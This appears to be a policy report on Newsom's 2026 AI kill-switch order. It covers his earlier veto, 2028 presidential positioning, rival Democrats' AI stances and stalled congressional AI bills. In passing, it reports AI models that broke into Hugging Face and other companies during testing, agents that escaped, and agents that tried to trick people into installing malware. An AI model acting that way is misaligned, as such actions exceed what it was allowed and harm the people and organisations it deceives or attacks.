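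The criticism of the vague terms is fair, but the comparison with SB 1047 is strained. In the March order the state acted as a customer, and a company that disliked the terms could sell to someone else. SB 1047 would have bound large developers whether or not they did business with the state. The agencies writing the certifications could also still set different terms for different uses.

R Street's argument applies better to the September order, though R Street was not discussing that order. The order's proposals concern frontier models and large developers, regardless of how anyone uses the models, which is the design Newsom had objected to in 2024. But Newsom asked for advice on whether the measures would work before proposing a law, the kind of evidence he had said SB 1047 lacked.

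The May 21 order, N-6-26, directs agencies to study AI's effects on layoffs, hiring and skills and, within 180 days, to recommend changes to the state law that requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs, according to StateScoop. The law firm Reed Smith lists twice-yearly employer reporting on AI's role in hiring among the order's main directives.

In its introduction, Newsom says that California's laws have proved innovation and economic growth "fully compatible with common sense guardrails" (Governor of California, 2026). When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he worried that it would curtail innovation. The two statements do not contradict each other, because the guardrails he was praising were mostly the lighter ones he had signed himself. But he was already presenting regulation as an achievement in May, two months before OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

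On September 10, eight days before the kill switch order, Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, Kuang reported. They continued his approach from 2024, when he signed bills about particular harms and vetoed the one about the models themselves.

### Did Newsom reverse himself?

Kuang described the September order as a "change of tune" on measures that Newsom had vetoed. This is true of the kill switch, which was part of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 included one, but it later appeared in the title of his press release.

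Newsom moved more gradually on audits, over more than a year. His experts recommended independent assessment in 2025. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which Senator McNerney's office describes as putting "one of the primary recommendations" of that group into law. In the order, he then went further and asked how to make outside evaluation compulsory.

Newsom did not answer the charge in the order. Its introduction lists his AI record from 2023 onwards and mentions the experts he convened in 2024, but leaves out the veto he announced the same day. The veto message gives him a partial defense. In it, he did not argue against a kill switch or audits in themselves, said California might need to act if Congress did not, and asked for evidence that has since arrived. The defense is weaker on the size threshold, which he criticized in 2024 but later accepted.

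Wiener has changed his position much less. In November 2026 he won the congressional seat Pelosi was giving up, two years after she helped defeat his bill. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he supports federal testing and auditing requirements, a strong federal regulator and a kill switch, and that he opposes broad preemption of state AI laws. "We need to slow this down," he said. The kill switch and auditing requirements are close to what he proposed for California in 2024.

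### Three explanations against the dates

Newsom attributes his change of position to new evidence. The incidents he cites in the order are also relevant to his reasons for the veto. He had warned that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, but the models that broke into other companies came from two of the largest developers. He had wanted rules to depend on where a system was deployed, but these models did their damage during testing, and one of OpenAI's had not been released, so a rule based on deployment would not have covered it. Someone who had sincerely held Newsom's 2024 position would have had good reason to reconsider it.

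The timing fits less well. Both companies had disclosed their incidents by July 30, so Newsom had about a month to ask lawmakers for an emergency bill before they left Sacramento. He signed the order more than eight weeks after OpenAI's statement. The incidents also cannot explain SB 53 or the expert report, which came a year earlier.

**A shift in opinion** fits the days just before the order better. On September 9 Newsom signed the bill delaying the auditor registry, and on September 18 he ordered the agency to make up part of the delay. The best-known new development between those dates was Amodei's call for a slowdown, which his rivals endorsed, and Coxon's resignation posts were still spreading. The September 9 signing is weak evidence of what Newsom wanted then, because a governor can only sign or veto a bill and he could not have given this one an earlier deadline. But the calls from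 company leaders clearly mattered to him, since he complained in his press release of federal inaction "when AI CEOs themselves are begging for regulation".

Wiener's office, which backed SB 1047, said in 2024 that polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support for the bill. If that is even roughly right, public support did not save it. People may have cared much more about the subject by 2026, and Kuang attributes the order to "growing public alarm". Company opinion had changed more visibly. In 2024 OpenAI warned that regulation would drive businesses away. By September 2026 its chief executive had endorsed a slower pace and the company had agreed to host outside evaluators. Newsom could now propose tougher rules with much less risk that the industry would unite against him.

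Kuang calls Newsom a likely 2028 presidential contender, and Newsom's releases often read like campaign material. He said that Trump and Congress were "asleep at the wheel", and the announcement of his advisers opened with the claim that Donald Trump "remains unplugged". He also called for national adoption of California's rules, which he didn't need to do to change state law.

Any explanation based on ambition also has to cover the veto, since reporters already saw Newsom as a possible future president in 2024, when he rejected the stricter bill. A candidate may have needed the tech industry's goodwill then and the votes of worried people later, but an explanation that fits opposite decisions equally well is hard to test. A better version of the argument relies on timing. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee, and if she had won, he would probably have had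 to wait until 2032. Her loss that November opened the 2028 race. SB 53 and the later orders all came after her defeat, so the dates fit ambition, but they also fit the ordinary course of the expert review he had set up before the election.

The attacks on Trump are also weak evidence of a new motive in September. The December 2025 statement from Newsom's office on the federal order against state AI laws had already accused the president of an "ongoing grift", and the March 2026 release was similarly critical. A governor with no plans to run for president would also have had reason to fight the federal order, because it threatened laws he had just signed.

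## What Harris, Pritzker and other 2028 Democrats said about AI

In *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, published by the news site Axios on the afternoon Newsom signed the order, Curi (2026) interpreted it as a presidential move. Curi called Newsom a "presumptive presidential candidate" who was "getting louder on AI", and argued that Democrats with national profiles were seizing on the alarm about AI that week and that Newsom would join them.

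Curi's case rests on three main points. First, the order dealt with independent auditors and kill switches, which Washington was debating that same week. Second, the announcement was also aimed at Washington. Its attack began with "Donald Trump and Congress asleep at the wheel", and it credited Newsom with strengthening AI safety "for all Americans", a larger public than a California governor serves. Third, two other possible candidates, former Vice President Kamala Harris and Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, spoke about AI within days of Newsom.

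Some of Curi's other facts suggest reasons for the order besides the presidential race. Legislatures in 47 states were considering more than 600 AI bills, 24 percent more than a year earlier, and presumably very few of the sponsors were planning to run for president. Newsom had issued his first AI order in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the two bills that the new order speeds up, and the leading companies were already working on ways to shut their models down, so the order put him in little conflict with them. Curi quotes nobody on why Newsom acted, and the argument that he was positioning himself for 2028 rests on the order's timing and tone and on what his rivals were doing.

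### From silence in August to statements in September

Four weeks before the order, most of the likely candidates were avoiding the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders had called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic contenders whether they agreed. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported on August 23 that only one answered directly and none backed a halt. About half did not reply, including Newsom, Harris and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing the idea, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

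By September 14, Newsom, Harris and Buttigieg had all taken public positions on regulating AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 had quickly changed the politics of the issue. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count by an X user, Michael Adams, of politicians who answered Coxon's post within about a day by calling for legislation. Adams found at least 22, all but three of them Democrats: two governors, seven senators and thirteen House members. Beeton names five of them as possible presidential contenders: Pritzker, Representative Ro Khanna of California, and Senators Mark Kelly of Arizona, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

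Beeton describes Newsom as part of the same rush, writing that the governor was "not to be outdone" when he announced on September 9 that he had signed the two bills on auditors and verifiers. Newsom may well have chosen the day with Coxon in mind, but he would have had to decide on the bills in September anyway, because the Legislature had passed them by the end of August.

The week before Harris spoke, former President Barack Obama told a private fundraiser that Democrats considering a 2028 run should put AI at the center of their agenda, according to Kalaycı (2026) in *Kamala Harris, Yapay Zeka Gelişimini Yavaşlatma Çağrısı Yaptı*, published by the Turkish news site Haber Aktüel. He cited the danger of a technology that was moving very fast in private hands. His remark shows that senior Democrats were discussing AI as a presidential issue before Newsom signed the order, though there is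 no evidence that Newsom was acting on Obama's advice.

### Harris on a slowdown and on China

On Monday, September 14, two days after Dario Amodei's essay, Harris posted a statement on X calling for AI development to slow down responsibly. She said the American public and many researchers had already wanted this before the industry's leaders joined them over the weekend. Kalaycı reports that she praised what AI was doing for medicine but warned that without sensible safeguards it could slip out of human control altogether. She asked Congress to create a federal oversight agency and Trump to seek an international treaty.

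A slowdown is a bigger and vaguer demand than anything in Newsom's order. Harris did not specify how much development should slow or who would measure it. Both of her requests, for a treaty and an agency, went to people who had shown no sign of granting them. A treaty needs a president willing to negotiate it and then two-thirds of the Senate, and an agency needs an act of Congress.

She expanded on her international proposals on October 14 at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, where she called three dangers existential: cyberattacks, AI-enabled weapons and systems that escape human control. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). She wanted AI developers "at the table" when governments design safeguards. She also wanted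 the United States to work with China on rules and standards, and argued that their rivalry should not prevent cooperation on shared risks. KFBK News Radio's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026) lists the federal overseer and the treaty among her proposals and contrasts her approach with Trump's focus on winning the AI race.

Cooperation with China is the part of her position that Republicans are most likely to attack. Vice President JD Vance, a leading Republican prospect for 2028, thinks heavy regulation could give China the advantage, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A governor also cannot copy this part of her position, because states do not make treaties. The July break-ins give her argument some support, since agents on the internet can reach a computer in any country, and even a strict American law would not bind a Chinese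 developer whose agents escaped in the same way.

### "I wouldn't run if she ran"

Curi wrote that Newsom acted "despite some deference" to Harris. The two rose through California politics at the same time without running against each other. In October 2025 both suggested in interviews that they might run for president, which raised the prospect of a first contest between them (Axios, *Newsom, Harris hint at 2028 White House runs*, 2025). The following February, on a book tour that many took for the start of a campaign, Newsom told CNN, "I've never gotten in the way of her ambition, ever." Wright reported that Newsom did not imagine he would in future, but that he also said "fate will determine that."

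In September Newsom went much further, saying of Harris in an interview with CNN's Jake Tapper, "I wouldn't run if she ran." ABC7 Los Angeles' *Newsom says he won't run for president if Kamala Harris runs* (2026) reported the remark on September 14, the day Harris called for a slowdown and four days before Newsom's order.

Newsom also said that he and Harris share so many supporters and friends that a contest would force those people to choose, and that every other Democrat would gain from it. He called the result "mutual assured destruction". Tapper countered that Harris had dropped out of one presidential race before voting began and lost another. Newsom conceded that this argument was "pretty good". Asked how he would decide, he said that a candidate needs "a big enough why" and has to "meet the moment", and that he could not run without his family's agreement.

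If he meant it, the order could help a Newsom campaign only if Harris stayed out of the race, and in October she told the Seoul audience that she was still thinking about running. On November 12, at the United Nations climate conference in Turkey, Newsom said that he would decide by early January, according to KFBK News Radio's *Newsom To Decide On 2028 Presidential Bid By January* (2026). The promise did little to restrict him while she remained undecided, and it did not stop him from preparing. In the first week of September he traveled through South Carolina, which is due to hold the first Democratic primary. Vendors sold "Gavin 2028" buttons outside his events, and people close to him privately called a White House campaign "the next thing", according to an Associated Press story that PBS published as *California made Gavin Newsom famous* (2026).

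### Pritzker and the Illinois audits

Pritzker responded to Coxon's resignation by calling for immediate action from the industry and from Washington. "When AI researchers are whistleblowing, we need to listen," he said in a statement quoted by Beeton. On September 18, the day of Newsom's order, he promoted his state's AI law. Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Pritzker replied that Trump was "neither of those things".

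Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July. According to Curi, the law requires AI companies to adopt their own safety frameworks for frontier models and a third party to report every year on whether each company is complying. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

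On this point Pritzker's Illinois has a stronger law than Newsom's California, where outside checks are still voluntary, but the Illinois audit is narrow. The auditor compares what a company did with what it had promised to do, so a company that promises little can pass easily. An auditor could find a developer in full compliance without learning whether its newest model will break out of a test. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Curi. California's agency recommended something close to that in November, along with minimum standards set by the state, which makes Newsom's proposals stronger than Pritzker's.

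Pritzker has the stronger statute but is not a front-runner. On December 1, Stokel-Walker profiled eight leading potential candidates and did not include him. The five Democrats were Newsom, Harris, Buttigieg, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia.

### Licenses, agencies and a "death machine"

Buttigieg, who holds no office, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on September 13 that "of course" AI "poses a threat to humanity", and he called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation, Beeton reports. He also said that having a Congress that does nothing and a White House that does nothing real is extremely dangerous for the country and the world.

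Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, used the same comparison and gave more detail. His five-step plan calls for certification of new models, legal liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency, according to Semafor. The criminal penalties would apply to releasing a model without certification, so the plan amounts to licensing. Just as an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, a model could not reach the public until someone had approved it. Newsom's order does not propose requiring approval before a release.

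Licensing at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Khanna's agency could in principle also supervise testing, just as nuclear regulators supervise a reactor before it sells power, but that would be much more intrusive.

Murphy described the companies as "in a blind race to build a death machine first", but his remedy was milder. He wanted a regulatory system that lets research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us", and said this would be easy to achieve. In August his office had referred Axios to a post in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "just whitewash", so at least his hostility to the companies predates Coxon.

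### Data centers and jobs

For much of 2026, the contenders who talked about AI focused mainly on data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and which many communities have turned against. Ocasio-Cortez has taken the hardest line. In December 2025 her spokesperson would not say whether she supported Sanders's proposed moratorium on building them, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). By May she was "going all in", according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026), and held up jars of brown water at a congressional hearing, saying it came from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data center.

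The bill she leads in the House, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would immediately stop the construction of new AI data centers until federal safeguards are in place, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. This would slow AI indirectly, since fewer new data centers would eventually mean less computing power for training bigger models. But existing data centers would keep running, as would the models companies have already trained. Her chief of staff declined to comment when Axios asked about halting the technology itself.

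Khanna supports a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, a change from his earlier position. He told Axios that developers had forced the projects on communities there. All three states are perennial presidential battlegrounds, and none is his own. Little in Newsom's order looks as clearly aimed at a presidential race.

Three governors, Pritzker, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, had competed for data centers with tax breaks and other incentives, but Axios (2026) reported that all three were backing away by February 2026. Pritzker has since revoked the tax breaks in Illinois, and Shapiro's administration now criticizes "irresponsible" projects. The senators have mostly taken narrower positions. Kelly's spokesperson said that communities that do not want a data center should not get one. Van Hollen and Cory Booker of New Jersey support a bill to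 make data centers cover their own energy costs.

Jobs divide the party differently, because unions fear AI but some of their members build data centers. At a June convention of the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, union leaders made clear that they did not support Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium. They had little praise for Newsom either. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) quotes Chrissy Lynch, who heads the federation in Massachusetts, on his recent executive order: "it's just more research, and what we need is action." She was evidently referring to the order on AI and work that he signed in May, but her criticism would apply about as well to the kill switch proposal in September.

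Khanna has said the most about work. In August he wrote to Anthropic that AI should not lead to mass unemployment and that a few companies should not end up controlling algorithms and data (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez has called for policies to protect workers displaced by AI.

The table compares the positions of eight contenders. A dash marks a subject on which the coverage of that person records no clear position.

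| Contender | Slowdown | Outside checks | Kill switch | Jobs | Data centers | Power of office in fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Not in the order; an "emergency brake" from December | Voluntary by law; asked how to make them compulsory | Asked for advice on requiring one | Ordered studies in May | — | Governor: signs bills, directs agencies |
| Harris | Yes, "responsibly" | Federal oversight agency | — | — | — | None |
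| Pritzker | — | Annual audits, compulsory from 2028 | — | — | Revoked tax breaks | Governor: signs bills, directs agencies |
| Buttigieg | — | Federal regulation like that of aviation | — | — | — | None |
| Khanna | No direct answer on a halt | Certification before release; new agency | — | Warned of mass unemployment | Pause in three states | House member in the minority |
| Ocasio-Cortez | No comment on a halt | Significant federal regulation | — | Protection for displaced workers | National moratorium | House member in the minority |
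| Murphy | Research should continue under regulation | Federal regulation | — | — | — | Senator in the minority |
| Shapiro | — | — | — | — | Criticizes "irresponsible" projects | Governor: signs bills, directs agencies |

Among these eight, only Newsom included a kill switch, although other Democrats had proposed bills that did. The last column explains some of the other differences. Harris and Buttigieg could call for a treaty or an aviation-style regulator without drafting anything, and members of the minority in Congress could write strict bills knowing that the majority would not pass them. Newsom and Pritzker had to deal with companies that would examine the details, so their measures are more modest and more exact.

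### Where the contenders stood in the polls

Newsom entered September as a leading contender. An early primary poll gave him about twice as much support as Harris, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom has twice more support than Harris*. Ocasio-Cortez had 12 percent and Buttigieg 11 percent, both close behind Harris, while Kelly and Shapiro were in single digits. Those figures suggest Newsom had around a quarter of the vote or a little more. An earlier survey by Politico and the Citrin Center at the University of California, Berkeley, had him ahead of Harris by only 25 percent to 19. The center mostly polls Californians, so its numbers may describe the two candidates' home state better than the country.

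Axios' *2028 Democratic power rankings, right now* (2026), a reporter's July 27 summary of what party insiders were telling him, instead put Harris first because of her large lead among Black voters and the party's preliminary choice of South Carolina to vote early, which would help her. That choice also makes Newsom's September trip there look more like campaigning.

In August, the polling organization Emerson tested several Democrats against Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in hypothetical general-election matchups. Axios reported that Newsom, Buttigieg and Ossoff each led both men by a few points, while Ocasio-Cortez trailed Vance 44 percent to 46 percent. Leads of a few points predict very little two years before an election.

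None of these surveys measured whether a candidate's stance on AI won or lost support, so they cannot show that the order helped Newsom. They do suggest that he had support to protect, because he was near the front of the field. A candidate in that position has more to lose by staying silent on the biggest story of the month than to gain from an unusual policy.

### Was the order a presidential move?

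Newsom's South Carolina trip and his aides' talk of "the next thing" show, independently of the order, that he was preparing for a possible campaign when he signed it. It is harder to tell whether those preparations explain the order or whether a governor with no such plans would have signed much the same document.

The strongest evidence for the Axios reading is the change between August and September. In August, Newsom, Harris and Buttigieg ignored a direct question about a pause, but all three spoke within a week of Coxon's resignation. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports the same trend across more contenders and a longer period. Upswing, a research firm, analyzed nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible contenders between January 1 and October 15. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly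 tripled in the releases, and Newsom was among those who commented more on AI.

The main limit of Upswing's count is that it covers only possible candidates. It cannot show that ambition drove the increase without evidence that Democrats who were not thinking of running talked about AI less. The count also covers technology more broadly than AI safety, and much of what the contenders wrote concerned data centers and phone bans in schools. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for tech regulation and has an interest in showing that the issue is rising.

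The responses to Coxon give a rough idea of what such a comparison might find. Most of the 22 politicians on Adams's list are not mentioned as 2028 candidates. On September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California AI laws jointly urged AI companies to slow down, citing agents that hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) had five signatories, including Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. None of them is a presidential contender, so the same news also moved politicians who had no White House campaign in view.

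The timing of Newsom's order fits a presidential strategy better than its contents do. The order moves up the deadline for a registry of auditors, which would not win a primary in South Carolina. It gives no instructions on data centers, which had become the contenders' most popular AI issue, or on jobs, which mattered most to the unions.

A moratorium would have angered the building trades, and a real slowdown could have cost California tax revenue and investment. Outside verifiers and a kill switch offended almost nobody, since two of the leading companies had endorsed the verifier bills and were already working on shutdown tools. The order was close to ideal for a front-runner who wanted to be seen leading on AI without making enemies, but it would have suited a departing governor with no further ambitions just as well.

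No aide has said on the record that the campaign shaped the order, and no leaked memo shows that it did. The closest thing to direct evidence of motive is Newsom's remark to Tapper that a candidate has to "meet the moment" and "represent the zeitgeist". The order fits that remark, since it came six days after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace. But Newsom was talking about how he would decide whether to run, and AI did not come up.

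The presidential race probably explains Newsom's announcement better than it explains the order itself. If he wanted only earlier deadlines and some expert advice, he had no need to claim leadership "for all Americans" or to put the hardest and least certain of the four proposals in the headline. The instructions to the agency follow from bills he had just signed and from incidents that were alarming officials in several states. His decision in January about whether to run will not show how much the race motivated him. If he runs, the order will look like preparation whatever he intended, and if he doesn't, the reason may only be that Harris entered the race.

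## Why Congress passed no AI safety law before the midterms

Congress was more active on AI in September 2026 than Newsom's press release suggested. In the week he signed the order, members of both parties were promoting at least six AI safety measures, two of which would have required a kill switch. None got a recorded vote in either chamber before the election. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but saw no quick path to a law. The obstacles differed from bill to bill.

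### The bills in mid-September

The table shows five of the measures as of the week of September 14 to 18. A dash means coverage of the bill mentions no effect on state law.

| Measure and sponsors | Main requirement | Who it covers | State laws | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophes; federal power to test models and block releases | Developers of the most advanced models | States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | In negotiation, no text published |
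| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Published safety frameworks | Large frontier developers | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Introduced in the House |
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department program to test models | Advanced AI systems | — | Introduced in the Senate; sponsors seeking a vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model; federal power to order a shutdown | Developers of the most powerful systems | — | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
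| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Kill switch under the company's control | AI companies | — | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |

The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported its terms for Reuters on September 11 in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

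Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. She could not establish what would count as reasonable. Even so, the draft went further than Newsom's order. He had asked for advice on outside checks, while the senators were discussing a federal power to keep a model off the market.

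The broadest bill in the House came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). It would also override state laws for three years, which would be the bigger change for companies in California because SB 53 already requires them to publish such frameworks.

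Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced their testing bill in September 2025, long before the July break-ins. That week they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in a letter obtained by Axios, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

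The two kill switch bills differ on who could use the switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control it, not the government. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). They introduced their bill two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Developers would also have to be able to "throttle" or suspend a model, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), which announced the bill.

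California's agency recommended a similar division of labor in November. The throttle resembles the emergency brake that Newsom later called a kill switch in his headline, so his idea was not new or particularly Democratic.

Bernie Sanders had the most drastic proposal of the week, a ban on superintelligence. He planned a briefing with AI researchers for Wednesday, the same day Kennedy planned to introduce his bill, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

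The sponsors could not agree even on which department should be in charge. Thune's group chose Commerce, as did Obernolte and Trahan, while Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Trahan said her choice would keep the work "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security agencies.

### Kennedy's bill and the fast track

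A bill normally goes through a committee, then a debate and a vote in the full chamber. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent, which passes a bill immediately if no senator objects. A single objection ends the attempt, but the sponsor can still try the ordinary route.

Kennedy chose the fast track because he thought nothing else could work in time. He told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably after them too. On the evening of September 16, he asked the Senate for consent to pass what *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) calls the AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

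Paul told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" for senators to regulate a whole industry in a single day. He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate how regulation should work, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His objection to this bill is reasonable, because nobody had settled how a kill switch would reach copies outside a developer's control, and a committee could have examined the problem. It is a less convincing defense of Congress as a whole, since Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had brought lawmakers and tech executives together to plan AI legislation three years earlier, and no safety rules had followed.

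Kennedy did not blame Paul alone. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," he said.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also failed to get an AI safety bill passed. Belmore (2026) reported on October 1 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked it. The Senate still had time to pass bills that nobody opposed, including two others from Warner, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency.

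Senators who favored some AI rules also used objections to block bills. On September 30, Cruz blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz was still negotiating the catastrophic-risk bill at the time.

### The Senate talks and the 60 votes

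Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, the tactic of extending debate to prevent a vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats to pass an AI bill even if every Republican had supported it, and Paul plainly would not have.

None of the bills got far enough to need 60 votes in the Senate, but the threshold still mattered in committee. Cruz's committee could have approved a bill with Republican votes alone, but a bill without Democratic support had little chance in the full Senate. He therefore needed a deal with Klobuchar before a markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the floor.

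In early September a deal looked close. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Within a day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported arguments over how far the bill should go, though Gold still considered it the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year.

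According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, while Republicans stressed a role for industry. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a "hoax", but he still wanted companies to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then put into law. A test has little value if the company can choose a lenient examiner, but a government examiner may lack the staff and knowledge to keep up. California's use of private verifiers approved by the state is one possible compromise, but the state had not yet approved any.

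Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had given feedback but was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch law and wanted strong federal standards with independent testing. So Klobuchar had to reach terms that Cruz could accept without losing Democrats who agreed with Cantwell.

Cruz canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On September 29, he and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and told Everett and Gold, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

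Newsom's order blames Trump and congressional leaders for the lack of federal rules. That charge fits the House better than the Senate, because House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want a bill at all. The two Republicans with the most control over the Senate schedule, Thune and Cruz, were helping to write one but had not given it priority. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's posts.

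### The fight over state laws

People who wanted a federal law disagreed about whether it should preempt state laws. Companies that operate nationwide generally prefer one set of rules to fifty, and many Republicans agree. A Democrat who accepts preemption gives up existing state laws for federal rules that may be weaker. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, while Trahan had accepted a three-year version.

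Supporters of preemption had tried several times before to pass it, each time without offering strong safety rules in exchange:

- In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Its backers chose the budget bill because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority.
- On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out. Tillis cast the only vote to keep it.
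- In late 2025 Trump pressed Republicans to put a ban in the annual defense bill. They left it out, and no separate vote on it took place.

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then withdrew her support and led the effort to remove the ban. The ban then had no chance of passing, so almost everyone who had favored it, including Cruz, voted with her. Blackburn said the final wording did too little for "kids, creators and conservatives". IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes her change of mind to a letter from 130 organizations about that wording. She wanted federal protections, such as a law on children's online safety, to come before preemption, which she did not oppose in principle.

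The Tech Oversight Project's *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium* concluded from the vote that Congress will take on the big technology companies whenever such measures reach the floor. The group campaigns against those companies, and voting to leave state laws alone is easier than voting to create federal ones. The claim could not be tested in September 2026 because no safety bill reached a vote.

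In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on preemption that its chair, Darrell Issa, called "perhaps the last" before members would start work on a bill, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told members that they could stop all state AI rules or override only some, such as those on frontier models. The same month Cruz presented his own federal framework, described in *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Its centerpiece, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A year later his position had changed considerably, and he was negotiating a duty of care and a power to block releases, but the talks had not produced a bill.

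After Republicans dropped a ban on state AI laws from the defense bill, Trump acted without Congress, signing his December 2025 order against those laws with Cruz beside him. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* includes a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws. The group credited the ban's removal to a bipartisan coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions.

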